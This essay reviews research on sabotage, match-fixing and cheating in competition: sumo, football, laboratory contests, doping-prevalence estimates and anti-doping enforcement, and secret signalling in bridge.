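Duggan and Levitt examined more than 32,000 sumo bouts from 1989 to 2000. About 26% of wrestlers finished with exactly eight wins and only 12% with seven, although evenly matched wrestlers should reach the two totals equally often. Extra effort by wrestlers who needed the eighth win could explain this gap. But the winner of such a bout lost more often than expected the next time the two men met, which looks like repayment. The suspicious wins also disappeared when the press was scrutinizing match-fixing.

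This evidence is indirect and does not prove that any particular bout was fixed. The schedule was also a permanent feature of the sport, so Duggan and Levitt had to compare bouts near the threshold with other bouts. But later events support their interpretation. In 2011 Japanese police found text messages in which wrestlers arranged results, and the sumo association cancelled its March tournament.

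Two wrestlers who fix a bout act together against the contest, harming spectators and wrestlers elsewhere in the rankings but not each other. Contest models usually assume instead that one competitor's gain is another's loss. Competitors can also do a milder version of this without any agreement. From the 1999/2000 season, the National Hockey League gave a point to teams that lost in overtime, hoping to reduce ties. Ties became rarer, but more games went to overtime, where both teams were sure of a point.

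### Did the players change, or the referees?

Most of these studies count penalties, and a penalty depends on an official's decision as well as a player's act. Del Corral and colleagues saw no reason to think referees had applied the rules differently after the Spanish reform. But *Favoritism Under Social Pressure* (Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast, 2005) showed that Spanish referees favoured home teams by shortening close matches that the home team was winning and lengthening those it was losing. When the rewards for winning increased, this bias changed accordingly.

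Referees could have become stricter in judo too. A referee might hesitate to give a fighter's opponent a score for a trivial infringement but be willing to give a warning that doesn't add to the opponent's score. This would produce earlier and more frequent first shido even if the fighters behaved as before. It explains the rise in second and third shido less well, unless referees had become stricter in general.

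A change in refereeing is a weaker explanation for the results in Spanish football. Referees do not decide how many defenders a team fields or how often it shoots, and both changed when a win became worth more. Red cards also rose for leading teams and fell for losing ones, so referees would have to have become stricter with the first group and more lenient with the second. Most likely, both players and referees responded, with the players accounting for much of the change.

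Together, the studies are good evidence that rewards and penalties affect how often familiar offences occur. They are weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because the effects were measured in different sports and depend heavily on what officials choose to penalise.

### Sabotage or hard play?

A foul may also be an honest tackle that the defender mistimed rather than sabotage, and a team that defends more will mistime more tackles. Leading teams could therefore foul more because they defend more, without any greater wish to harm an opponent.

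Henrich Greve describes a way to separate some of these motives in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. He and two colleagues used player positions recorded every tenth of a second in 1,492 matches of a top European league to compare moments that led to a foul with similar moments that did not. Players fouled more when the attack was otherwise more likely to produce a goal, which suggests calculation. But a player who had just lost the ball was 67% more likely to foul than the danger alone would justify, which Greve attributes to temper. Players in the lead also fouled 12% more than the calculation warranted.

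Time-wasting is easier to interpret, because a slow goal kick is unlikely to be an accident. In a related study of 2,231 matches, the same researchers estimated how much each team would gain from one less minute of play. Delays closely tracked this value, and could take up to five minutes of an average 59 minutes of actual play. Many pauses lasted only a couple of seconds, too short for a referee to punish, so a count of cards would miss them.

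Other conduct is never recorded. In the 2006 World Cup final, the Italian defender Marco Materazzi provoked France's Zinedine Zidane, who struck him and was sent off, leaving Italy to play against ten men. A study that measured sabotage by dismissals would count the offence against France and miss Materazzi's part. Secret acts are even harder to count, particularly outside sport. Chowdhury and Gürtler found almost no field studies of sabotage in other settings, because hardly anyone records it. The closest they cite is a survey by Drago and Garvey (1998), in which Australian employees helped each other less when their pay depended on how they compared with colleagues.

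The records also provide little evidence about how competitors discover new methods. Spanish defenders knew how to foul before 1995 and judo fighters knew how to stall before 2009, so the reforms made them use familiar options more. A new method may not appear in the statistics even when everyone can see it. Bodyline, for example, would not show up in a count of penalties from the 1932–33 Ashes series, because it was legal at the time.

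## Laboratory contests: sabotage observed directly

In laboratory contests, researchers supply the means of sabotage, so they do not have to rely on referees' records. They know how much sabotage each participant committed, what it cost and what the participant could gain from it.

### The three-worker model with real people

Harbring and Irlenbusch tested their model of three workers and one prize with 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt. Each group had a principal, who played the employer, and three agents, who played the workers. Groups and roles stayed the same for 30 rounds.

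At the start of each round, the principal set the agents' total pay at 300 or 600 talers, the experiment's currency, and chose a prize spread of 0, 48, 96, 144 or 192 talers. With a spread of 0, all three agents received the same fixed pay. Each agent then chose an effort level from 0 to 100 and a sabotage level from 0 to 50, and paid for both. The computer added a random element to the outputs and showed all three to the group. The principal earned more when total output was higher.

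The basic version avoided loaded words. Its instructions described two types of players, and the agents chose a "number A" (effort) and a "number B" (sabotage).

Effort and sabotage both increased with the prize spread, as the model predicts, but less steeply.

| Change for each extra taler of prize spread | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.292 | 0.110 |
| Sabotage | 0.083 | 0.041 |
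| Output | 0.125 | 0.030 |

Raising the spread by 96 talers therefore added about 4 units of sabotage instead of the predicted 8, and about 11 units of effort instead of 28. Output rose by only a quarter of the predicted amount because effort fell further short of its prediction than sabotage did.

Doubling the agents' total pay raised effort by about 9 units but left sabotage unchanged. Harbring and Irlenbusch think agents wanted to repay a generous principal. Working harder repaid the principal and improved an agent's own chance of the prize, whereas giving up sabotage would have reduced that chance.

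A weakness of the design is that the principals chose the spreads. A principal whose agents had been sabotaging each other might have changed the spread in response, so the link between spread and sabotage may run in both directions. The same link appeared in a later experiment with Indian vegetable packers, in which the researchers set the spreads.

### Sabotage with nothing to win

The model predicts no sabotage under fixed pay, because sabotage costs money and there is no prize. Agents in the neutral version still averaged 5.7 units of sabotage, compared with 11.0 when there was a prize. By the model's cost formula, 5.7 units cost 1.6 talers, less than one euro cent. Some agents may have been careless, or curious about what number B did. Others may have wanted to hurt the principal, or to have the highest output on the screen.

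Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014), in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, tested whether rank alone can motivate sabotage. They had 585 French students decode numbers into letters in two-minute periods and paid each student one euro per period regardless of performance. Students could read magazines at their desks instead. In most versions, participants then saw their rank within a group of three, and the groups changed every period. Some participants could pay five cents a point to lower another group member's score. In a separate version, participants could pay the same price to inflate their own score.

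In a typical period, 7% of participants paid for sabotage, and 35% did so at least once in ten periods. When the screen showed a gold medal for the best performer and a donkey hat for the worst, these figures rose to 14% and 51%. About as many participants inflated their own score at least once in a session, 35% without the symbols and 41% with them.

Carelessness can't explain much of this. Saboteurs aimed mainly at the person ranked just above them or tied with them, and without the symbols they spent an average of a fifth of the period's pay on sabotage. Up to a point, participants who worked harder also tended to sabotage more, so many of them were adding sabotage to their effort rather than replacing effort with it. Some of the sabotage looks like revenge, since people who had just lost points to an unknown saboteur were more likely to sabotage in the next period, even though they were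 now in a different group.

Dishonest reporting is a less blatant way to sabotage a rival. In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) asked 160 students, in groups of eight, to print letters and put them in hand-addressed envelopes for half an hour. Each student then counted everyone else's envelopes and rated their quality from 0 to 1. A US Postal Service letter carrier, who had no stake in the result, later did the same. Students earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality, and in the tournaments the best producer also got $25.

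In one of the tournaments only the supervisor's assessment affected pay, so students could not gain by underrating a rival. They still credited each other with nearly one envelope fewer, out of about twelve, than the letter carrier did. This gap is only marginally significant, but students with no bonus to compete for had, if anything, been slightly generous to each other. When the students' reports affected pay, the gap grew to two envelopes. Carpenter and colleagues attribute about half of the larger gap to an emotional reaction to competing and the rest to strategy.

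### Restraint when sabotage would pay

A student who cared only about the $25 should have reported zero envelopes for all seven rivals. Carpenter and colleagues recorded only nine zeros in roughly 280 reports. Somewhat under half of the reports still matched the letter carrier's count exactly.

Students were more willing to mark down the quality of rivals' work than to miscount it, perhaps because a low rating is easier to pass off as an honest opinion. They systematically undercounted only rivals who had produced more than they had, reporting a lead of four envelopes as a lead of about three. This fits the prediction that contestants sabotage their strongest rivals, but they undercounted by far less than would have served them best.

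Honesty may explain this, but so may embarrassment, since a supervisor was counting the same envelopes and would have noticed a zero. The experiment cannot separate the two, although people motivated by honesty would behave very differently from people avoiding embarrassment if nobody were checking.

Harbring and Irlenbusch's averages show less sign of restraint. When there was a prize, agents chose 11.0 units of sabotage on average, which is within the model's predicted range of 4 units at the smallest spread to 16 at the largest.

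### Naming it and talking about it

Harbring and Irlenbusch also ran a version that described an employer and employees and called number B "sabotage". In another version, all four members of a group could send typed messages to the whole group.

| Version | Average sabotage | Under fixed pay | With a prize | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 9.5 | 5.7 | 11.0 | 15.4 |
| Employment wording, with "sabotage" named | 7.1 | 2.3 | 9.9 | 20.8 |
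| Open chat | 4.4 | 1.4 | 8.2 | 34.7 |

The overall fall from 9.5 to 7.1 is only weakly significant in a comparison of groups. Sabotage fell by 60% under fixed pay, where saboteurs gained nothing from it, but by only 10% when there was a prize, and that smaller fall could be chance. Only 12 groups used the employment wording, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the name seems to have discouraged pointless sabotage more than profitable sabotage. We can't attribute the effect to the name alone, because this version also introduced employers, employees and work.

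Chat had a larger effect, much of it because groups used the messages to agree on high fixed pay in return for hard work. Principals chose fixed pay in 60% of rounds, compared with 29% in the neutral version, and average output more than doubled. Sabotage was also lower in rounds that still had a prize.

The effects of chat on effort and sabotage disappeared in the last round, when nobody had any future cooperation to protect. This suggests that the prospect of further rounds sustained the agreements more than any change of attitude did. The evidence is not conclusive, because one round provides far less data than thirty.

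### Expecting sabotage from others

The possibility of sabotage can reduce effort before any sabotage occurs. In the envelope experiment, students produced an average of 13.7 envelopes without a bonus and 14.8 with one, but they averaged 12.3 when rivals' reports affected the bonus. Charness and colleagues found that telling participants their rank raised the average score from 23.2 to 28.8, but when others could sabotage them, the average was 25.5 before deductions.

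Carpenter and colleagues attribute the fall in the envelope experiment to expectations. Only 60% of students in the tournament with peer reports said they had expected an accurate count, compared with 88% across the whole experiment. Those who expected accuracy produced more and undercounted others less. But the researchers asked about expectations after the students had submitted their reports, so students who had cheated or worked slowly might have excused themselves by saying they expected others to be dishonest.

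Dato and Nieken (2018) provide stronger evidence in *Gender Differences in Sabotage* because they changed what participants expected of their opponents. Their 384 participants competed in pairs, with 300 talers for the winner and 120 for the loser. Men sabotaged more than women and also expected more sabotage from their opponents. In one version, participants first saw how much sabotage people in similar positions had chosen in another part of the experiment. Men's and women's expectations then converged, and so did their sabotage. At least some sabotage therefore seems to be a response to what people think their rivals will do.

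### Choosing a smaller prize spread

Lazear's remedy for sabotage was a smaller prize spread, and principals in the laboratory moved towards it without advice. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's neutral version, principals offered a prize in 59% of rounds. When agents could not sabotage each other, principals offered one about 85% of the time and most often chose the largest spread. Harbring and Irlenbusch describe a similar result from Falk, Fehr and Huffman (2008), in which each of two agents could either destroy all of the other's output or leave it alone. Agents sabotaged less often when spreads were small, and principals chose smaller spreads when sabotage was possible.

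Workers may want a smaller spread too. Dugar and Kamei (2025), in *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics*, recruited 630 experienced vegetable packers in West Bengal, India. In groups of three, they each had three minutes to pack as many tomatoes as they could, as well as they could. The total prize money was 1,400 rupees in each of the main schemes, but the winner got 200, 500 or 800 rupees more than each of the other two. A day's wage in the area was roughly 400 to 600 rupees. Either an outside expert or the other two group members counted the tomatoes and rated the packing. When the members judged, an expert also secretly assessed every basket, and the researchers treated the difference between the two assessments as sabotage.

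The researchers assigned each worker two spreads to try, and the worker then chose between them for a third round. Among those who tried the smallest and largest spreads, group members marked quality down by 6 percentage points and undercounted by about one tomato under the smallest spread. Under the largest, they marked quality down by 20 percentage points and undercounted by about four tomatoes.

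| Choice between two spreads (rupees) | Chose the smaller when an expert judged | Chose the smaller when group members judged |
|---|---|---|
| 200 or 500 | 1% | 43% |
| 500 or 800 | 0% | 77% |
| 200 or 800 | 0% | 91% |

Workers who had faced a bigger increase in sabotage under the larger spread were generally more likely to choose the smaller one. Workers still avoided the larger spread in another version where it came with more total prize money.

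The expert-judged and peer-judged groups came from different villages and took part in different months, so local differences may have affected the comparison. Those differences are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0% versus 91%.

The expert-judged groups almost always chose the larger spread, which Dugar and Kamei's simplest model did not predict. If workers care only about money and effort, they should prefer the smaller spread even with an honest judge, because a larger one makes everyone work harder for the same average pay. Dugar and Kamei suggest that workers value winning for its own sake, which would fit the French students' sabotage for rank. Overconfidence about winning could also explain the choice.

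### What the laboratory leaves out

The usual criticism of these experiments is that students play for small sums. Harbring and Irlenbusch's largest prize spread was worth just under one euro a round, and their participants earned about €19 for two hours. The experiment with vegetable packers partly answers this criticism, because the packers were doing their own trade and the largest prize spread exceeded a day's wage. They too lied much less than would have been most profitable. Under that spread, group members gave an average quality rating of about 51% to baskets that the expert rated at 72%, although a rating of zero would have served the raters better.

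Most of these experiments put the harmful option on the screen, which is a more serious limit for the present question. Participants may take a button that lowers someone's score as a hint that the researchers expect them to use it. They also face no fine or dismissal for using it. But people who know that researchers are watching may behave better than usual. Because these influences could raise or lower the rate of sabotage, the share of saboteurs in a laboratory is a poor estimate of the share in a workplace. Comparisons between versions of the same experiment are more reliable, since the same influences apply to both.

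The envelope and tomato experiments come closer to showing that people think of actions outside the game on their own. The researchers asked participants for a count and a rating, and participants had to realize that a false report could help them. But false reporting is a familiar tactic, and the researchers measured only the kinds of harm they had anticipated.

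## Doping: what tests, surveys and inquiries show

Outside the laboratory, competitors who secretly break a rule try to leave no record of it. Researchers have worked harder to measure doping than any other secret offence. For one world championship in 2011, they had drug tests, two anonymous surveys and blood measurements from overlapping groups of athletes. The doping rates from these sources ranged from 0.5% to 44%.

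### What a positive test means

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) coordinates drug testing in international sport. WADA reported that 0.78% of samples worldwide tested positive in 2024, according to the *Activity Report 2025* (2026) of the French anti-doping agency, AFLD. AFLD's own rate was similar, at 0.75% in 2024 and 0.82% in 2025.

The rate of positive tests is a share of samples, and testers may sample the same athlete many times a year. Some positive results come from athletes who have permission to take the drug for a medical condition. A negative result is harder to interpret. Faiss, Saugy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes* that many drugs leave the body quickly, and that small doses leave testers even less time to find them. They add that drug tests prioritize avoiding false accusations, so they miss some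 doped athletes.

Suppose 20% of athletes dope and a sample from a doped athlete has a 4% chance of testing positive. Then 0.8% of samples will be positive. If only 1% of athletes dope but their samples have an 80% chance of testing positive, 0.8% of samples will again be positive.

Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. Dawn's *WADA names India worst doping offender for third straight year* (2025) reported 260 positives among 7,113 Indian samples in 2024. Srivastava's *India tops world body's doping numbers again* (2025) compared India's rate of 3.6% with China's 0.2% (43 positives in 24,214 samples). Indian athletes may dope more, or Indian testers may be better at choosing whom to test. A low rate can also mean that officials are hiding positive results, as they did in Russia.

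### A survey that needs no confessions

Athletes have good reason to lie if asked outright whether they dope. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) cites a German study in which 0.2% of elite athletes admitted doping when asked directly, while an indirect method gave an estimate of 6.8%.

The indirect method, randomised response, uses chance to disguise each person's answer. Ulrich, Pope and colleagues used it at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and at that year's Pan-Arab Games in Qatar, which included many sports (*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, 2018).

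Each athlete took a tablet computer and thought of someone whose birthday they knew, without telling anyone who it was. If the birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered whether that person was born in the first half of the year. If it fell later in the month, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly broken anti-doping rules in the past 12 months by using a prohibited substance or method. Both questions used the same two buttons, so only the athlete knew whether a "yes" was an admission of doping or an answer about a birthday.

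Researchers can still estimate doping in the whole group. Let λ be the share of athletes who press "yes", p the chance of getting the doping question, and π the share who dope. About two-thirds of birthdays fall after the 10th, so p is 2/3, and about half the people who get the harmless question should say yes. If everyone follows the instructions,

λ = pπ + (1 − p)/2, and so π = (λ − (1 − p)/2)/p

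The study's *Appendix* (2017) gives the numbers for Daegu. About 550 of the 1,202 athletes (45.8%) pressed "yes". Around 401 athletes should have been given the harmless question, and half of those, about 200, would have said yes to it. The other 350 or so yes answers came from the roughly 801 athletes given the doping question. Dividing 350 by 801 gives about 44%, and the published estimate, from unrounded figures, is 43.6%.

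The 95% confidence interval is 39.4–47.9%, about one and a half times as wide as it would be if everyone had honestly answered a direct question. For the 965 athletes surveyed at the Pan-Arab Games, the estimate is 57.1% (52.4–61.8%). Drug tests at the same events detected doping in 2 of 440 athletes in Daegu (0.5%) and 24 of 670 in Qatar (3.6%). Part of the gap between the survey estimates and the test results is expected because the survey covered a whole year, and an athlete could have stopped taking a drug weeks before the event.

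The confidence intervals allow for chance but not for athletes who ignored the instructions. Doped athletes who distrusted the tablet and pressed "no" would make the estimate too low. If a fifth of the dopers in Daegu did this, the true figure was about 55%. Athletes who pressed "yes" without reading the question would make the estimate too high. According to calculations in the *Appendix*, if 20% of athletes did that, the true figure was 23%, and if 30% did, it was only 9%.

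Some athletes may have answered carelessly. Those who responded fastest said yes more often, possibly because they had already pressed "yes" twice to start the survey and kept pressing it. Without the fastest 30%, the estimates fall to 31% in Daegu and 49% in Qatar, and leaving out more athletes changes them only slightly. Ulrich and colleagues concluded that at least 30% of the athletes in Daegu and at least 45% in Qatar had doped.

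### A second survey of the same athletes

The researchers also tried a counting survey at both events. In Daegu the same athletes took both surveys, while in Qatar the tablet assigned each athlete to one or the other. The counting survey listed four statements about birthdays and one about doping, and the athlete reported only how many were true. Zero and five shared a button, so that an answer of five would not reveal that the athlete had doped. Petróczi and colleagues estimated from these answers that 21.2% of athletes in Daegu (9.7–32.7%) and 10.6% in Qatar (1.8–19.4%) had doped.

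These estimates have problems of their own. Each birthday statement is true about half the time, so a group with no dopers should report an average of two true statements, and doping can only raise the average. The average in Daegu was 1.8, which, taken literally, would mean that a negative percentage of the athletes doped. The athletes also pressed the "0 or 5" button about twice as often as expected, 154 times instead of about 75.

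Any estimate of doping therefore depends on why the counts were too low. Petróczi and colleagues assumed that some athletes pressed one of the low buttons whatever the true count was, and estimated that 32% did so in Daegu. In *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (2023), Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues assumed instead that athletes in general left out some true statements, through caution or because they lost count. On that assumption, the same answers imply that at least 37% doped in Daegu and 40% in Qatar. Petróczi's assumption fits the Daegu answers better, while Ulrich's is the better fit for Qatar.

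Answers to a harmless control question about vitamins and other supplements favour the birthday survey. That survey estimated that 70% of athletes in Qatar used them, close to the figure from earlier research, whereas the counting survey gave an implausible 8.6%.

The birthday survey has a different weakness. In parts of the world many births go unrecorded, and people later put 1 January on forms. An athlete who thinks of someone with that birthday gets the harmless question and has to answer yes, which inflates the estimate just as pressing "yes" without reading does. If 10% of athletes in Daegu thought of such a person, the true doping figure was about 35%, and if 20% did, it was about 23%. Excluding the athletes who answered fastest would not correct this error, because athletes who thought of a 1 January birthday were following the instructions.

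Other results also suggest that the birthday survey overestimates doping. A similar survey of British club-level athletes gave an estimate of 55%, compared with 13% from the counting method. In Qatar, the respondents included 63 shooters, 53 table tennis players and 20 chess players, which makes the 57% estimate harder to believe.

The figure of 44% is therefore too uncertain to quote as the share of elite athletes who dope. But even the counting survey's estimate for Daegu is about forty times the share of tests there that came back positive. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, by Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), pooled 34 studies with more than 43,000 athletes. As summarised in *Charting the Scientific Landscape of Indirect Estimation Models in Doping Prevalence Research*, it estimated that 14.3% of competitive athletes had doped in the past year and that 22.5%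 had done so at some point in their lives. These figures are rough too, because where researchers checked, an average of nearly 29% of respondents had not followed the survey's instructions.

### Estimates from blood

Blood measurements don't depend on honest answers. Officials took blood from every athlete in Daegu and again at the 2013 World Championships in Moscow. Faiss and colleagues used the results to estimate how many endurance athletes were blood doping, which means raising the number of red blood cells so the blood carries more oxygen. Athletes can do this with a transfusion or with erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that makes the body produce more red cells.

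The researchers combined seven blood measurements into one score. They then calculated how the scores would be distributed if nobody doped and if everyone took small doses of EPO. The athletes' actual distribution lay between the two. In 2011 it was 18% of the way from the clean distribution to the doped one, so they estimated that 18% of endurance athletes were blood doping (14–22%). In 2013 the estimate was 15% (12–19%).

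| Measure in Daegu, 2011 | Who | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug tests | 440 athletes | Substances still detectable at the event | 0.5% |
| Birthday survey | 1,202 athletes | Any knowing doping in the past year | 43.6%, or 31% without the fastest answers |
| Counting survey | 1,203 athletes | Any knowing doping in the past year | 21.2%, or at least 37% under Ulrich's assumption |
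| Blood scores | 569 endurance athletes | Recent blood doping | 18% |

Petróczi and colleagues regard the blood figure as support for their 21%, but the support is weak because the two methods covered different conduct in different groups. A sprinter who took steroids should count in the surveys but would not appear in the blood estimate.

The blood estimate also depends on assumptions about the blood values of undoped athletes. Living at altitude changes these values, and since nobody had recorded where the athletes in Daegu had trained, the researchers had to guess how many had been at altitude. The estimates for individual countries are very rough. The highest, 89%, came from 19 athletes, and its interval extended to an impossible 114%. Still, the estimates differed widely between countries and several were zero, so the average of 18% probably describes few teams well.

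### The athlete biological passport

Officials use similar measurements to catch individuals. The athlete biological passport is a record of one athlete's blood and urine values over time. It is used to detect the effects of doping on the body, whereas an ordinary drug test detects a particular substance. A new drug that increases red blood cells should therefore change the recorded values even if officials have never heard of the drug and have no test for it. Officials have to anticipate the effect but not the method, and the passport can't reveal a method that doesn't change the measured values.

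*Athlete biological passport* (Dragčević, Pandžić Jakšić and Jakšić, 2024) explains that each athlete's limits start from values typical of the population and adjust as that athlete's samples accumulate. Suppose that healthy men have between 135 and 175 grams of haemoglobin per litre of blood, and that one runner's samples have always fallen between 140 and 150. A reading of 165 would be normal for another man but suspicious for him. Experts would then consider whether doping, illness, altitude or ordinary variation best explains it.

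The experts are necessary because even clean athletes sometimes fall outside their limits. If one in a hundred clean samples does, an athlete who gives 43 samples has about a one-in-three chance of at least one such result. *Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence* (2024) defends a banned athlete who had given 43 valid samples. Two of his haemoglobin values were outside his own limits, one of them after a legal blood donation, but all were within the normal range for the population. The paper argues the athlete's side, so it can't settle the case, but it shows how much can depend on the experts' judgement.

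By 2018 sports bodies had punished more than 100 athletes on the basis of their passports, according to *Application of the Athlete's Performance Passport for Doping Control*. Testers also used passports to decide whom to target, and ordinary tests then caught more users of EPO and similar drugs.

Athletes adapted to each improvement in testing. Faiss and colleagues write that many athletes returned to blood transfusions once laboratories could detect EPO. No reliable test existed for a transfusion of the athlete's own stored blood. Others took doses small enough to clear the body quickly. Small doses also tend to change the passport less, but they presumably help less too, so the passport may limit how much athletes gain from doping even when it doesn't catch them. *Current anti-doping policy* (2007) describes an earlier switch from an injected steroid that had become detectable to pills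 that left the body sooner but had worse side effects.

Athletics adopted the passport in 2011, and Faiss and colleagues expected blood doping to fall by 2013. Their estimate fell from 18% to 15%, which could easily be chance. This is weak evidence that the passport failed. The athletics federation had announced the blood testing before the 2011 championships, so some athletes may already have stopped doping by then, and there was no comparison group without passports.

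### Organised doping

Tests and surveys treat doping as an individual athlete's decision, but inquiries into East Germany, the US Postal cycling team and Russia found organisations that supplied the drugs, planned their use and helped athletes avoid detection.

East Germany made doping a secret state programme in 1974. Doctors and coaches gave steroids to thousands of athletes, including teenage girls, and told many of them that the pills were vitamins. Scientists studied which doses worked and how long before an event the athletes had to stop taking them. The national laboratory, which the International Olympic Committee had approved, tested athletes before they travelled abroad, and those who tested positive stayed at home. The molecular biologist Werner Franke and the former discus thrower Brigitte Berendonk uncovered much of this in government files after the state collapsed. In 2000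 a Berlin court convicted the former head of East German sport and a leading sports doctor of helping to cause bodily harm.

The state, not the athlete, was the optimizer here. A swimmer who believed she was taking vitamins had not considered doping, so her lusory attitude could not have prevented the doping. The state also paid people to search for better doping methods, a step that the economic models leave out.

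The US Postal cycling team evaded the testers without controlling them. Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France every year from 1999 to 2005, mostly with that team. In 2012 the US Anti-Doping Agency published sworn testimony from 26 people, including 15 riders, that team staff had organised the use of EPO, testosterone and transfusions. Riders often had warning of tests and avoided testers when they might test positive. Witnesses said the team produced a backdated prescription when Armstrong tested positive for a steroid cream in 1999. He denied doping for years and admitted it in 2013, after losing all seven titles.

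In Russia, people responsible for enforcing anti-doping rules helped cover up doping. Grigory Rodchenkov, who had run the Moscow anti-doping laboratory, described the scheme to The New York Times in 2016, and WADA appointed the Canadian lawyer Richard McLaren to investigate. McLaren concluded that the sports ministry had decided which positive results the laboratory would report. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, laboratory staff and the security service secretly swapped athletes' urine for clean samples. McLaren found that more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports had been involved in the cover-up or benefited from it between 2011 and 2015.

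Some international officials also covered up doping. In 2020 a French court convicted Lamine Diack, who had led the world athletics federation until 2015, of corruption. Biological passports had flagged Russian athletes for suspected doping, but the athletes paid the officials who received the results to delay or bury their cases.

The Russian scheme also makes the 2013 estimate less secure. The Moscow laboratory analysed the blood samples from that year's World Championships, and Faiss and colleagues corrected its readings because they differed systematically from those in Daegu. This difference doesn't show that anyone tampered with the samples.

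Drug tests played only a small part in exposing these programmes. The evidence came mainly from files after a government fell, from teammates under oath and from officials who changed sides. Inquiries show how a scheme worked but not how common such schemes are. They can also leave individual guilt uncertain. In 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned the Sochi sanctions on 28 Russian athletes because the evidence against each of them was insufficient, even though the evidence of the scheme was strong.

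### The Goldman dilemma

In the 1980s, the American physician Bob Goldman began asking athletes whether they would take a drug that guaranteed success but killed them within five years. People often cite this question to support the claim that athletes would do anything to win. *Health and Performance Challenges in the Era of Human Enhancement* (2025) describes a poll of 198 aspiring Olympians, mostly American, in which more than half said they would take the drug. When researchers later put the same scenario to 211 athletes, who competed at levels from regional to international, only about 1% said they would.

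The 2025 paper interprets this as a change in sporting culture, which is possible, but the samples also differed. The earlier one included powerlifters and the later one included regional competitors, so comparing the polls can't separate a change in attitudes from a difference in who answered. Neither poll offered anyone a real drug, and some athletes may have said yes to show how much they wanted to win, or no because it was the respectable answer.

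*Carbon monoxide and other "tricks" in sports* (2026) still repeats the high figure, that over 50% of elite athletes would consider the bargain, without mentioning the later result. The polls differ too much for the question to give a reliable estimate of how many athletes would dope. It is an even worse guide to sabotage or violence, which it does not cover. The evidence on actual doping is consistent with many athletes refusing risks far smaller than death.

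### The Enhanced Games

Some critics want to remove anti-doping rules. *Current anti-doping policy* proposes medically supervised doping, partly because secrecy makes it hard to learn which drugs are dangerous. The Enhanced Games, first held in Las Vegas in May 2026, is a commercial competition that lets athletes use many drugs banned elsewhere. Some competitors trained in Abu Dhabi beforehand while taking performance-enhancing drugs, according to *ESPN's E60 Documentary Examines The Enhanced Games And The Impact Of PEDs* (Pelshaw, 2026).

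The Enhanced Games produced only one performance better than a world record, although the athletes earned life-changing sums, according to *The Enhanced Games is betting big on steroids* (Murphy, 2026). Every swimmer was due to receive some money, wherever they finished, according to *Enhanced Games Announces Swimming Events and Prize Money Format* (Folsom, 2026). For 2027, the organisers have offered $10 million to anyone who beats Usain Bolt's 100-metre record (*Why the Enhanced Games offer of $US10 million*, On Line Opinion, 2026).

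A single record is poor evidence that the drugs do little. The field was small, many of the world's best athletes stayed away, and some existing records may have involved doping. A better test would compare each athlete's times before and after taking the drugs with those of similar athletes who trained just as hard without them.

The American swimmer Hunter Armstrong competed at the Enhanced Games without drugs, although the rules allowed them (Stewart, 2026, *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games*). He told Stewart that eight national-team swimmers had asked him how to enter the next Games, though they may be more interested in the money than in the drugs. Armstrong's choice shows that permission alone does not make every competitor dope, whereas the simple doping game predicts that equal athletes will all dope when the expected penalty is zero. But athletes who might return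 to tested competition still have a reason to stay clean, so the rules elsewhere may have restrained some of those in Las Vegas. If every competition dropped its ban, athletes who wanted to stay clean would have no tested competition to enter.

Removing the rule also changes what counts as acting outside the game. An athlete who openly takes a permitted steroid is preparing for the event, much like one who buys better shoes. That choice is little evidence of whether the athlete would break the remaining rules, for example by secretly taking a drug that even the Enhanced Games forbids.

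## Rules and enforcement: what contained the conduct

Even the Enhanced Games forbid some drugs, and any organiser with rules has to get competitors to follow them. Organisers can block the channels that cheats use, look for results too good to have been achieved honestly, write rules broad enough to cover acts nobody has thought of, or rely on what competitors expect of each other.

### Closing the channel: bridge

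Bridge is a card game between two pairs, and each player at first sees only their own 13 cards. Partners may tell each other about their cards only through their bids and the cards they play. A secret signal gives such an advantage that the laws of bridge call using a prearranged one "the gravest possible offence".

Early signals between bridge partners were simple. In 1957 the Swiss player Jaime Ortiz-Patiño noticed that an Austrian pair held their cards in odd positions. He took notes and worked out that the positions showed how many aces each of them had. At the 1965 world championship, observers accused the British stars Terence Reese and Boris Schapiro of using their fingers to show how many hearts they held.

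Bridge organisers responded by taking away the means of signalling. Players used to speak their bids, so tone of voice could carry information. Bidding boxes replaced speech with printed cards. In 1975 the world championship introduced screens, which run diagonally across the table so that partners cannot see each other during the bidding.

At the same championship, two Italian players, Gianfranco Facchini and Sergio Zucchelli, were accused of tapping each other's feet under the table. A committee could not match the taps to their bids or play, and the officials reprimanded the pair without convicting them of cheating. Organisers then put barriers under the tables as well.

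Neither barrier blocks sound, so partners can still signal by coughing. At the 2013 world senior bridge championship, the American Eddie Wold noted when his German opponents, Michael Elinescu and Entscho Wladow, coughed. His captain, Donna Compton, compared the notes with the hands overnight and worked out the code. Officials tracked the pair's coughs at another tournament, and all 19 recorded hands fitted the code. The World Bridge Federation banned both men for ten years and stripped the German team of the title.

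A larger scandal followed in 2015, when the Norwegian player Boye Brogeland publicly accused two former teammates, Lotan Fisher and Ron Schwartz of Israel, of cheating. He had lost a match to them and then studied the records of their play. Other players then reviewed videos of past championships and concluded that Fisher and Schwartz signalled by where they placed the board, the tray that holds the cards. They also concluded that Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes, who played for Monaco, showed high cards by the angle at which they laid a card down. Both methods used objects that players on each side of the screen have to see. A leading German pair confessed to other violations, and the organizers of the world championship withdrew their invitation to a leading Polish pair the day before play began.

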